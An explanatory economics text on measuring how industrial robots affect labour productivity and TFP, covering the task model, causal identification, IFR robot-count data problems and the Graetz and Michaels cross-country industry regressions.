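# How Industrial Robots Affect Productivity: Evidence from Industry and Regional Regressions

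## Robots, labour productivity and the problem of cause and effect

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that moves in three or more axes and does factory work such as welding, painting, assembly and packing. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) reports that firms in the United States and western Europe had about four times as many robots in 2007 as in 1993, and that carmakers owned more than a third of them. Labour productivity is the output of an hour of work. The best-known estimate of how much robots raise it comes from *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which finds that they added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Judging whether that is a lot, and whether robots caused it, depends on how productivity is measured and how the researcher separates the effect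 of robots from everything else that was changing in the same factories.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is value added per hour worked. Value added is the value of output minus the cost of the materials, parts and services a producer buys, and economists adjust it for price changes so that inflation is not counted as growth. Output per hour can rise because people work in better ways or because each worker has more machinery.

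Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves the machinery out. It is the output growth left over after growth in labour and capital has been accounted for, with each input weighted by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The OECD calls the same quantity multifactor productivity. Its *Productivity patterns across industries* describes it as the part of labour productivity growth that "capital deepening" (more capital per hour worked) does not explain. A country can therefore have years of good labour productivity growth with hardly any TFP growth if its firms keep buying machines.

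Researchers measure robot use and labour productivity for firms, industries, regions and whole countries, and each level captures different effects. Firm data show exactly who bought robots, but a firm that adopts them may grow by taking customers from rivals that did not. Industry data net out these shifts between rivals but omit workers who leave for another industry. Regional data include some of those workers, along with the local shops that depend on their wages, but omit buyers elsewhere who benefit from cheaper goods. Country data include all of these effects, but there are few countries, and they differ in many ways besides their use of robots.

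### Tasks, cost savings and the demand for labour

Most of this research rests on the task model, in which producing anything means completing a list of tasks. The survey *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) gives the example of making a car, which involves designing it and procuring, assembling and welding the parts. People can do every task on the list, and machines can do some of them. Within a single task, the model treats people and machines as perfect substitutes, which describes welding better than serving a customer. Automation means that machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. Replacing an old crane with a faster one is a different kind of progress, because it doesn't take any tasks away from people.

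Firms adopt robots for a task only if that lowers its cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo define the cost saving as

π = 1 − (γ_L × R) / (γ_M × W)

where R is the rental price of a robot, W is the wage, and γ_M and γ_L are the amounts of the task that one robot and one worker get through. The fraction is the cost of doing the task with robots divided by the cost of doing it with people. In their calculations for the United States they assume that a robot does the work of three people and that π is about 0.3, a figure they base on evidence surveyed by the Boston Consulting Group. Together those two numbers imply a robot that rents for 2.1 times a worker's wage (1 − 2.1/3 = 0.3).

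Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because robots take over tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect raises demand because production gets cheaper, so output grows and the remaining tasks need more people. Despite its name, the productivity effect refers to this rise in labour demand, not to the gain in output per hour that statisticians measure.

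For TFP the model gives a short formula. In Restrepo's version, the gain in an industry or firm is approximately

TFP gain = labour share × share of labour's tasks automated × cost saving

### An 11 per cent gain and a 0.6 per cent gain

An invented factory shows how much the two measures can differ. Its value added is 100. It uses 100 hours of work at a wage of 0.6, so labour costs 60 and the remaining 40 goes to the owners of its buildings and machines. The factory then rents robots for 5.4 to do tasks that used 10 hours of labour and cost 6. The rent stands for the yearly cost of owning the robots, so it counts as income to capital and stays inside value added. The factory makes as much as before.

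Hours fall from 100 to 90, so output per hour rises by about 11 per cent. The cost of producing the same output falls from 100 to 99.4. The formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 10% × 10% = 0.6 per cent. Growth accounting gives the same figure, because a 10 per cent cut in hours with a weight of 0.6 reduces inputs by 6 per cent, and the robots add back 5.4 per cent. Almost all of the 11 per cent is capital deepening.

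Changing the price of the robots makes the point more sharply.

| Cost of the robots | Cost saving on the automated tasks | Rise in output per hour | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 5.4 | 10% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 4.2 | 30% | 11% | 1.8% |

Output per hour rises by the same amount in every row, including the one in which the robots save nothing, because value added per hour equals the wage divided by labour's share of value added. In the factory, this is 0.6/0.60 = 1 before the robots arrive and 0.6/0.54 = 1.11 after. If the wage does not change, value added per hour can rise only if labour's share falls. Many studies of firms measure productivity by sales per worker. Restrepo points out that when a firm's sales per worker rise relative to those of a competitor that pays the same wages, the firm has become more capital-intensive or skill-intensive, but not necessarily more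 productive.

The gain to the wider economy depends on what happens to the ten hours of labour the factory no longer needs. Suppose the displaced workers find jobs elsewhere and produce 6 there, while building the robots uses 5.4 of the economy's resources. The economy gains 0.6. If the workers stay unemployed instead, the factory's output per hour rises by the same 11 per cent, but the country produces no more than before and has to spend 5.4 of its output on robots. It is worse off, apart from whatever the free time is worth to the workers. A researcher with data only on the factory could not tell these cases apart.

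The productivity effect would also do little for the workers in this factory. If the price falls by 0.6 per cent and customers buy 0.6 per cent more, the factory needs roughly half an hour of extra work. Sales would have to grow by 11 per cent to restore all ten hours. Restrepo calls technologies like this, which displace workers but save little money, "so-so".

Real robots may save more than a tenth of the cost of a task, but a large coefficient on labour productivity is weak evidence of a large gain on its own. It is therefore important that Graetz and Michaels also found higher TFP and lower output prices where robot use grew. Those outcomes change when costs fall, whereas the 11 per cent in the example does not depend on any fall in costs.

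### Why a raw correlation misleads

Suppose a researcher plots growth in output per hour against growth in robots for a few dozen industries and finds an upward slope. Robots may have raised productivity, but several other explanations would also fit the data.

One problem is reverse causality. Success may lead firms to buy robots, since full order books and rising output give them both the money and a reason to automate. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, which uses French data for 1994 to 2013, shows clear signs of this. Firms that import robots are larger and more productive than others in the same narrow sector, and they import after a period of expansion. Graetz and Michaels raised the same worry about their own industry data. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a similar problem in a downturn, where a recession in Detroit would hit the car industry there and reduce both employment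 and robot purchases by local firms.

Another problem is omitted variables, which are causes that affect both robot adoption and productivity but are missing from the data or the analysis. If a car plant installs robots in the same years as new design software and a new line layout, any of the three could explain a gain in productivity. Wages can also be an omitted variable. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention the possibility that American carmakers bought more robots because their unions pushed wages up. Higher wages also change how many people a firm employs, and so its output per hour, even if it buys no robots.

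Measurement error works differently. Researchers count robots imperfectly; in the main international dataset, for example, about 30 per cent of robots have no industry attached, and someone has to allocate them. If the errors are random, they flatten the slope:

estimated effect = true effect × (variance of true robot growth / variance of recorded robot growth)

If a third of the variation in the recorded robot counts is random error, the estimate is a third too small. Errors that are not random can bias it in either direction. Booming industries tend to inflate the estimate and noisy counts tend to shrink it, so the direction of the overall bias in a raw correlation is hard to guess.

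### Regression, fixed effects and instruments

A regression fits the line that best describes how an outcome changes with robot use, holding constant the other variables the researcher includes. The slope of the line is called the coefficient. The researcher can hold constant only what is recorded in the data, and much of the skill is in finding ways around that limit.

A small invented dataset covering carmaking and clothing in two countries illustrates the main methods. By construction, one more robot per thousand workers raises output per hour by exactly 1 per cent. Carmakers add more robots than clothing firms because more of their tasks suit robots. A boom in demand adds 8 percentage points to growth on its own and also leads firms to buy four more robots per thousand workers. In the first pair of columns, the boom affects all of country 1. In the second pair, it affects carmaking in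 country 1 and clothing in country 2.

| Industry | Robots added per thousand workers (country-wide boom) | Growth in output per hour (country-wide boom) | Robots added per thousand workers (scattered boom) | Growth in output per hour (scattered boom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, country 1 | 8 | 18% | 8 | 18% |
| Cars, country 2 | 4 | 6% | 4 | 6% |
| Clothing, country 1 | 4 | 14% | 0 | 2% |
| Clothing, country 2 | 0 | 2% | 4 | 14% |

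A simple regression gives a slope of 2 in both cases, twice the true effect, because it credits robots with the boom.

A fixed effect controls for everything constant for one country, industry or region. In a regression on changes, like this one, it controls for that unit's trend. With a fixed effect for each country, the regression compares cars with clothing in the same country. Under the country-wide boom, carmakers in each country added four more robots than clothing firms and grew four points faster, so the slope is 1 and the problem is gone. Under the scattered boom the slope is still 2, because a country fixed effect removes only what a country's industries share.

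The remaining method uses an instrument, a variable that shifts robot adoption and affects productivity only through it. The share of an industry's tasks that a robot could do works here, since it is high for cars, low for clothing and unrelated to which firms had the boom. The first stage of two-stage least squares (2SLS) regresses robot adoption on the instrument. It predicts the average for each industry, which is 6 added robots per thousand workers for carmakers and 2 for clothing firms. The second stage regresses growth on this predicted adoption and ignores the remaining variation in adoption. Average growth was 12 per cent in cars and 8 per cent in clothing, so a difference of four robots per thousand workers goes with a difference of four percentage points in growth, and the estimate is 1 under either boom. 2SLS also deals with random errors in counting robots, as long as they are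 unrelated to the instrument.

The estimate is reliable only if the instrument is related to productivity growth solely through robot adoption. Suppose that carmakers in both countries also gained four points of growth from new design software. Carmaking is now eight points ahead of clothing on average, but the researcher still divides by four robots, so the estimate doubles to 2. No statistical test can fully rule this out, because the researcher never observes the growth that would have happened without robots. The error is larger when the first stage is weak. If the instrument had moved adoption by one robot instead of four, the same software would have produced an error four times as large.

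Acemoglu and Restrepo provide an example, though their main outcomes are employment and wages. To isolate the part of American robot adoption that comes from better technology, they predict it from adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A recession in Detroit should have little to do with how many robots Swedish carmakers buy. They then assign the industry figures to American local labour markets according to each area's mix of industries. In the first stage, one more robot per thousand workers on the European measure is associated with about 1.15 more on the American one. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts adoption, is about 34, above the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. They acknowledge that the design would fail if a shock such as import competition hit the same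 industries in every advanced economy and led firms everywhere to automate at once, a problem that a strong first stage does not rule out.

### Questions to put to an estimate

Estimates differ first in the outcome they measure, which may be value added per hour, value added per worker, sales per worker or TFP. As the factory above shows, one of these may reveal little about another. Estimates also differ in which robots the researchers counted and what they divided that number by. The change in the robot stock per million hours worked and the change per thousand workers produce coefficients of quite different sizes from the same factories.

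A regression coefficient compares industries or regions, so the estimated effect of robots depends on which ones are in the sample. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, showed that the findings of Graetz and Michaels depend heavily on the choice of industries. They argue for keeping to manufacturing and mining, where robots are actually used and the industries are more alike. It also matters why some industries or regions adopted more robots than others. If a study uses an instrument for adoption, the reader can check the first stage and consider whether the instrument could have affected productivity in some other way. If a study identifies no particular source of the differences in adoption, its estimate is a correlation, however many controls it includes.

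The last problem is scaling the estimates up to a whole country. A regression across industries or regions compares the more robotised with the less robotised, so it misses any effect common to all of them through wages, prices or national income. Estimating a national effect takes further assumptions, which can change the answer a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points in the affected area relative to others. They put the fall for the United States as a whole at 0.2 points, after allowing for cheaper goods and capital income that spread to other areas. The national figure comes from a model of trade between local economies and depends on assumed values for several parameters, including the 30 per cent cost saving.

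## Counting robots by country and industry

Most studies of robots and productivity take their robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association whose members include the main robot makers. It has published figures by country, industry and application since 1993. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) point out in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, their review of these data, that the IFR collects them mainly to inform its members about their market. The data therefore divide carmaking and electronics, the biggest customers, into many detailed classes but group nearly all services into one.

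### What the IFR counts as a robot

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) gives the IFR's rules for what counts as an industrial robot, which follow the international standard ISO 8373 with small deviations. The robot must move in at least three axes and run a task program, so a manipulator that an operator steers with a joystick does not count. Its owner must be able to change its motions without altering its mechanics, and to adapt it to a different job, with new parts if necessary.

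These conditions exclude a lot of automatic machinery. Conveyors, lifts and knitting machines don't qualify because they do only one job or need an operator. The IFR also excludes equipment designed for one larger machine and controlled by it, such as loaders for machine tools. Driverless carts that move goods around a factory are service robots, but if a cart carries an arm, the IFR counts the arm separately as an industrial robot. An arm of a typical industrial design counts as an industrial robot even if it is used to mix drinks in a bar.

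An industry can be heavily automated but own hardly any robots, as may be the case in modern weaving. If firms buy other machines along with robots, those machines are an omitted variable in a regression that includes only robots.

### Suppliers' reports and the latest totals

Robot makers report to the IFR how many robots they delivered to each country, by the customer's industry and separately by application. National robot associations send their own figures, which the IFR uses to check the makers' reports and fill gaps. Jurkat and colleagues put the coverage at more than 90 per cent of the world market. They also note that the IFR records only robots sold on the open market, so it leaves out robots that companies build for their own plants.

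Many suppliers report shipments because they do not know when the robot starts work. A robot that leaves the maker in December may spend months with the engineering firm that builds it into a production line, and a reseller may send it on to another country. Delays of a few months hardly affect a change measured over fourteen years, but they can distort comparisons between consecutive years.

According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, the world's stock of industrial robots rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 59 per cent of them in China. The table lists the five largest markets and their shares of the existing stock, which the IFR (2025) published a year earlier.

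| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world stock, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 43.5% |
| United States | 38,500 | 8.4% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 9.7% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 8.4% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | 6.0% |

Electrical and electronics manufacturers bought the most robots in China, 96,400, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers bought 78,900, and metal and machinery firms bought 78,700.

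Robot density, the number of robots divided by labour input, ranks countries differently from the number of robots alone. The IFR (2026) gives South Korea 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Singapore 873, Germany 469 and the world 152. It calls the world figure a new peak, although it had published 177 a year earlier. China's figure changed much more, from 567 in the 2025 report to 166 in an IFR release of June 2026. The likely reason is a change in the employee figure used. China had about 2 million robots at the end of 2024, so a density of 567 implies about 36 million manufacturing workers and a density of 166 implies about 122 million. Because density depends on the labour figures used, densities from two editions of the same report may not be comparable.

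Sources also measure robot density in different units. The IFR counts robots per 10,000 workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo per 1,000 workers, and Graetz and Michaels per million hours worked. If a worker works 1,800 hours a year, one robot per million hours equals 1.8 per 1,000 workers, or 18 per 10,000.

### From deliveries to a stock

Suppliers report new robots, but output this year depends on all the robots in use, including those bought years ago. The IFR estimates that stock by adding up the last twelve years of installations, so each robot counts in full for twelve years and then drops out at once. Japan is the exception, because its national association reports the stock directly.

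Graetz and Michaels assume instead that a tenth of the stock wears out every year:

stock this year = 0.9 × stock last year + robots delivered this year

Suppose an industry with no robots buys 100 in year 1, 200 in year 2 and 300 in year 3, and then stops buying.

| Year | Robots delivered | Stock, twelve-year rule | Stock, 10% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 290 |
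| 3 | 300 | 600 | 561 |
| 12 | 0 | 600 | 217 |
| 13 | 0 | 500 | 196 |
| 14 | 0 | 300 | 176 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 158 |

From year 3 to year 12, the measured stock stays the same under the IFR's rule and falls by 344 robots under depreciation. By year 15 it is zero under the IFR's rule, but more than a quarter of the year 3 stock remains under depreciation. If an industry buys 100 robots every year, its stock eventually levels off at 1,200 under the IFR's rule and 1,000 under depreciation.

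The IFR's rule also implies a depreciation rate, the share of last year's stock that drops out of the count during the year. When purchases are growing, few robots are old enough to retire, so this rate is low. Jurkat and colleagues calculated an average of about 4 per cent a year across countries between 1993 and 2019, and about 7 per cent for the world total. Of the constant rates they tried, a rate of 5 per cent gave stocks closest to the IFR's. The implied rate was also low in 2025. Factories installed about 600,000 robots and the stock grew by about 420,000, so about 180,000 robots, or 4 per cent, left the count.

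Nobody has measured how long robots last on this scale. Müller reports that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a service life closer to fifteen years than twelve. German tax schedules depreciate robots over five or six years, and the cheap models that have recently become common may last less than five.

The choice between the IFR's rule and 10 per cent depreciation matters most for a productivity regression when industries bought their robots at different times. If every industry had bought on the same timetable, one robot stock would be a fixed multiple of the other, and only the scale of the coefficient would change. But carmakers bought early, and 10 per cent depreciation writes down their old robots faster than the IFR's rule does, which reduces their measured lead over industries that started late.

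### Robots with no industry attached

Suppliers do not always know or report which industry a robot went to. Graetz and Michaels exclude about 16 per cent of deliveries on average because they are not assigned to an industry. The figure for Australia in 2007 is 82 per cent. Jurkat and colleagues found a higher average, 45.2 per cent of robot stocks across all countries from 1993 to 2019, because their average gives small markets the same weight as large ones such as Germany. In western and northern Europe the average was 27.9 per cent, and the share has fallen sharply since 2005.

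Suppose the unclassified Australian robots went to the same industries as the classified ones, in the same proportions. A recorded rise of one robot per million hours would then represent a true rise of about 5.6, and a regression on Australian industries would give a slope 5.6 times too steep. A country fixed effect would not correct this, because it subtracts the same amount from every Australian industry, whereas the error multiplies each one. Allocating the missing robots in proportion to the classified ones, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, fixes the scale if the assumption holds. If the missing robots went mostly to a few industries, the measured differences between industries are wrong, and the slope may be too flat instead.

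Some gaps arise because the IFR, to protect its members' business secrets, does not publish a figure based on fewer than four suppliers. If only three companies sold robots to a country's pharmaceutical firms, the IFR moves those robots to an unspecified chemicals class, or to a broader class if that one also has too few suppliers. Pharmaceuticals then show zero deliveries. Jurkat and colleagues explain that the rule affects deliveries from 2014 onwards but not the IFR's own stocks, so a stock can rise in a year with no recorded deliveries. A researcher who builds stocks from deliveries would count the industry's old robots wearing out but miss their replacements.

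Only eight countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Norway) have robot figures by industry for the whole period since 1993. For other countries, researchers have to impute each industry's starting stock, usually by splitting the national total according to the industry's share of deliveries in later years. If a country had 1,000 robots in 1993 and its carmakers owned 700 of them but took only half of later deliveries, the imputed stock for carmakers is 500, which is 200 too low. With 10 per cent annual depreciation, this error shrinks to 46 by 2007, so the calculated increase is 154 robots too large. The method therefore overstates robot growth in industries that adopted early and then slowed down, and understates it in latecomers.

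### Breaks in the national series

Before 2001, Japan's figures included dedicated machines that the IFR's definition excludes. Deliveries were then counted under the IFR definition, but the old machines stayed in the stock until they reached the end of their assumed life. A regression that spans the change would show a loss of robots that never happened, and probably a larger one in industries such as electronics, where dedicated assembly equipment is common. Graetz and Michaels avoid this problem because their 17 countries do not include Japan, but this leaves out one of the world's largest robot users.

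Through 2010, the figures for the United States also cover Canada and Mexico. In 2025 the three countries installed about 24 per cent more robots than the United States alone. If the proportions were similar earlier, dividing the combined figure by American hours overstates American robot density by about a quarter. The error largely cancels in a comparison of growth rates between 1993 and 2007 because it affects both years. A comparison of 2007 with 2015 is less reliable because the switch to separate figures looks like a fall in American robots.

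The data sources also changed. Müller notes that before 2004 the North American figures covered only members of the industry association, and that suppliers began reporting in the present form, by country, industry and application, in 2005. Both changes happened during the period Graetz and Michaels study. If the early counts missed more robots than the later ones, part of the measured growth comes from better counting.

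### Matching robots to output and hours

Robot counts alone don't measure productivity, so researchers have to match them to data on output and labour. The usual source is EU KLEMS, a database of output, prices, hours and capital by industry for European countries and several other advanced economies. It has 28 industries, and Graetz and Michaels could match 14 of them to the IFR's classes.

Even where IFR and official industries match, their boundaries can differ. The IFR puts car tyres and windscreens under car parts, whereas official statistics put them under rubber and glass. Jurkat and colleagues recommend reclassifying them to match the official statistics before combining the data, but this works only where suppliers reported the detailed classes. The matched industries are also broad. "Transport equipment" combines carmakers with shipyards and aircraft factories, which use far fewer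 robots, so its robot density understates robot use in car plants. Any productivity gain in those plants is likewise averaged with growth in the rest of the group, and with only 14 industries per country, researchers cannot separate the two.

### A few industries bought most of the robots

Bekhtiar and colleagues list the average robot density in each of these 14 industries, giving every country equal weight.

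| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Robots per million hours, 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 | 8.07 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 | 3.34 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 | 1.67 |
| Electronics | 0.95 | 2.26 | 1.32 |
| Food | 0.34 | 1.55 | 1.21 |
| Wood products | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.84 |
| Other minerals | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Mining | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
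| Paper | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Education and research | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agriculture | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Utilities | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The gaps between countries are even larger than the averages show. Among the country-industry pairs in Graetz and Michaels, the median change in robot density from 1993 to 2007 was about 0.02 robots per million hours worked, and the largest was over 28. Density rose by an average of 1.8 in manufacturing and mining and only 0.03 in other industries, so the mean across all pairs is about 1.3, roughly sixty times the median.

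With a distribution this skewed, a few observations can largely determine the regression slope, because an observation's influence grows with the square of its distance from the mean. A pair with a change of 28 is about 27 away from a mean of 1.3, and a pair at the median is 1.3 away, so the first has over 400 times the influence of the second. If one car industry with a very large rise in robots also had an unusually good decade for some other reason, it could produce the whole result. Researchers usually take logarithms of skewed data, but that fails here because many industries started with no robots. Graetz and Michaels instead rank the changes by percentile, which has its own drawbacks.

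### Falling prices and changing quality

The price of robots affects both the cost saving in the previous section's task model and what a count of robots means. *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a longer working paper by Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), calculates average robot prices by dividing the value of each national market by the number of robots delivered. The prices are in thousands of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

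| Market | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 112 | 79 | 62 | 53 |
| Germany | 99 | 49 | 58 | 50 |
| South Korea | n/a | 28 | 22 | 22 |
| China | n/a | n/a | 45 | 32 |

Prices roughly halved in North America and Germany. The decline was uneven, partly because of exchange rates. The average German price was $47,000 in 2001 but $85,000 in 2009. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the yearly value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000.

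A fall in the average price of robots can reflect lower prices or a shift to smaller robots. The IFR tried to separate the two for the years 1990 to 2005. Five multinational makers supplied list prices for two defined models, along with their payload, accuracy, speed and reach, and the IFR estimated what a robot with 2005 characteristics would have cost in earlier years. List prices fell by 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the country. Adjusted for quality, the 2005 robot cost less than a quarter of what it would have cost in 1990. This estimate assumes that costs rise in proportion to improvements in the mechanical parts. The IFR has since dropped the price index because of the work involved and its confidentiality rules.

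The robot is about a third of the cost of a working installation, which also needs software, safety equipment and engineering. Halving the robot's price would cut the total cost by about a sixth if the other costs stayed the same.

The stock figures count every robot equally, so a small arm that moves phone parts counts the same as a large one that lifts car bodies, and a robot from 1993 counts the same as one from 2019. If newer robots do more work, robot services grow faster than the count, and the estimated effect per robot includes the improvement in quality. Comparisons between countries are also less reliable, because an average robot in North America cost more than twice as much as one in South Korea in 2019.

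### Japanese shipments and customs records

Japanese data partly solve the price problem. The Japan Robot Association records both the number and the value of its members' shipments by application, so researchers can calculate separate prices for welding and assembly robots. Industries depend on these applications to different degrees and so face different robot prices, which some economists use as an instrument for adoption. However, the data cover only shipments by Japanese makers, and the domestic series is affected by the 2001 change of definition.

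Customs records give the value of robot imports for many countries and, where the authorities grant access, the name of the importing firm. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, the French study mentioned earlier, used these records to compare robot importers with other firms in the same sector. Import values also reflect some of the difference between large and small robots, unlike the IFR's counts.

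Import data measure robot adoption poorly in countries that make their own robots. Chinese suppliers accounted for 55 per cent of China's installations in 2025, and those robots may never have crossed a border. In import data, a German or Japanese firm that buys from a domestic maker would look like a firm without robots. If such firms end up in the comparison group, the estimated gap between adopters and others is too small. The importer may also be a reseller or an engineering firm that installs the robot in someone else's factory, in which case the robot is recorded under the wrong company and often the wrong industry.

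## Comparing industries across countries: the Graetz and Michaels study

Graetz and Michaels compare 14 industries in each of 17 countries (the United States, South Korea, Australia and 14 in Europe). Each of the 238 country-industry pairs, such as food processing in Spain or transport equipment in Germany, is one observation.

For each country-industry pair, Graetz and Michaels calculate how much output per hour and robot density changed between 1993 and 2007. Economists call a change between two distant years a long difference. The study stops at 2007 because EU KLEMS has many gaps after that, and because the financial crisis caused large swings in output that had nothing to do with robots. Yearly data would have given many more observations, but Graetz and Michaels wanted long-run trends and expected the extra years to add more noise than information. One change per pair shows nothing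 about timing, so an industry that bought robots in 1995 and became more productive in 2005 looks the same as one in which the productivity gain came first.

### The regression and its controls

The main regression is

Δln(VA/H) = β₁ + β₂ × rank + β₃ × controls + ε

for each industry in each country. The left-hand side is the change in the natural logarithm of real value added per hour. A small change in logs is close to a percentage change (0.10 is a rise of about 10.5 per cent), but larger ones are not (0.57 is a rise of 77 per cent). Dividing by 14 gives approximate growth per year. The rank is the pair's position, from 0 to 1, when all pairs are put in order of their change in robot density. The coefficient β₂ is therefore the difference in growth between a pair at the top of the order and one at the bottom. The last term, ε, is the growth that the other terms leave unexplained.

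The first control is a fixed effect for each country, which removes the country's average growth. The next two are the industry's initial wage and initial capital per hour of labour, because high-wage or heavily mechanised industries might have grown at a different pace anyway. Graetz and Michaels also control for changes in capital per hour and in the share of capital that is information and communication technology (ICT), in case firms that bought robots were also buying other machines and computers.

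Graetz and Michaels acknowledge that controlling for these changes in capital can remove some of the effect they want to measure, because a firm may change its other equipment partly in response to cheaper robots. Robots are also part of the capital stock, but they supplied only about 2 per cent of all capital services in the 14 industries.

### Weights and standard errors

Graetz and Michaels weight each industry by its share of the country's hours worked in 1993. Every country has the same total weight, so Hungary counts as much as the United States. The table lists averages across countries for ten of the industries. The weights in the last column are approximate, calculated from each industry's average hours.

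| Industry | Robots added per million hours | Change in log output per hour | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 8.1 | 0.61 | 4% |
| Chemicals | 3.3 | 0.52 | 6% |
| Metal | 1.7 | 0.40 | 7% |
| Electronics | 1.3 | 1.13 | 5% |
| Food | 1.2 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Paper | 0.14 | 0.45 | 5% |
| Education and research | 0.06 | −0.03 | 16% |
| Agriculture | 0.03 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Construction | 0.02 | 0.03 | 20% |
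| Utilities | 0.02 | 0.43 | 2% |

Construction and education together have more than a third of the weight in the regression. They added almost no robots and their output per hour barely changed, so they pull the fitted line down where robot adoption is low. Agriculture, paper and utilities also added few robots, but their output per hour grew about as fast as in the metal industry. The positive slope therefore depends a good deal on construction and education. The main dispute about the study became whether such industries belong in the sample.

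A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. The usual formula assumes that observations are independent, but a new welding technique affects car plants in every country, and a German recession affects every German industry. Graetz and Michaels therefore cluster the standard errors by country and by industry, which allows for related errors within each. In their 2015 working paper, which did not cluster the main results, the standard error on the 0.57 estimate discussed below was 0.12. With two-way clustering and the capital controls, the estimate is 0.66, with a standard error of 0.24. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.1, or between 1.4 and 8 percentage points of growth a year. Even this range may be too narrow, because clustering works poorly with as few as 14 industries.

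### Ranking the changes in robot density

Ranking deals with the skew described in the previous section. The pair with the largest increase in robots has a rank of 1 whether it added 10 robots per million hours or 28, so it can no longer determine the slope on its own. Graetz and Michaels also found that productivity growth is roughly linear in the ranks but not in the raw changes.

However, ranking discards the distances between pairs. Bekhtiar and colleagues calculated that the increase in robot density was 0.087 robots per million hours larger at the median than at the 5th percentile, and 7.823 larger at the 95th percentile than at the median. The second gap is about 90 times the first, but both span 45 percentiles, so the regression treats them as equal. With a coefficient of 0.57, each corresponds to a difference of 0.26 in log output per hour, or about 29 per cent.

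A rough calculation shows how large 29 per cent is. Suppose, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, that one robot does the work of three people, and that each person works 1,800 hours a year. An extra 7.823 robots per million hours would then replace about 42,000 of those hours, or 4 per cent, and raise output per hour by about the same percentage. An extra 0.087 robots would replace about 470 hours, or 0.05 per cent. Both are far below 29 per cent. The robots could still be responsible if they made it possible to redesign whole production lines or improve the product. But the estimate would then include the effect of everything that came with the robots, and even that explanation is hard to believe for the lower half of the ranking.

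Bekhtiar and colleagues also estimated the regression with two other measures of robot adoption, the raw change in density and the change in the logarithm of one plus density. Adding one keeps industries without robots in the sample. The coefficients were 0.65 for the rank, 0.035 for the raw change and 0.44 for the logarithm. The next table applies them to the average increase in four industries. The rank column gives growth relative to a country-industry pair at the bottom of the ranking, and the other two give growth relative to no change in robot density.

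| Industry | Robots added per million hours | Implied change in log output per hour, rank | Implied change, raw density | Implied change, log of one plus density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 8.07 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Metal | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Food | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Education and research | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Transport equipment added nearly seven times as many robots per hour as food, but with ranks its implied gain is only slightly larger. Education added almost none, yet with ranks its implied gain is half that of transport equipment. The results have the same sign but differ widely in size. Bekhtiar and colleagues nevertheless accept that ranking removes a lot of noise, and it makes the estimates more precise. In the 2015 paper, the raw and logarithmic coefficients became small and imprecise once Graetz and Michaels added industry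 fixed effects.

### Results for output per hour

With no controls, the coefficient on the rank is 0.36. Adding country fixed effects raises it to 0.57, which implies that output per hour grew about 4.1 percentage points a year faster at the top of the ranking than at the bottom over the fourteen years (0.57/14 = 0.041). Average growth across the sample was about 2.4 per cent a year. Most country-industry pairs are closer together in the ranking, and two pairs a quarter of the ranking apart would differ by about one point a year.

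The coefficient rises with country fixed effects because some countries grew fast with few robots. Output per hour rose by 0.56 log points in Hungary and 0.44 in Ireland, although each added only about 0.1 robots per million hours. Italy added 1.4, but its output per hour rose by only 0.17. Hungary and Ireland were catching up with richer economies in many ways, so comparing them with Italy hides any effect of robots. Country fixed effects remove such comparisons.

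The coefficient is 0.66 with the wage and capital controls, so the effect of robots doesn't seem to be a by-product of ordinary investment or computers, at least as far as EU KLEMS measures them.

Industry fixed effects change the estimate more. They remove each industry's average growth across countries, so the regression compares German carmaking with British carmaking rather than carmaking with construction, after allowing for the average difference between the two countries. The coefficient falls to about 0.35, or 2.5 percentage points a year from bottom to top. Graetz and Michaels use this cautious estimate to calculate their figure of 0.36 percentage points for annual growth.

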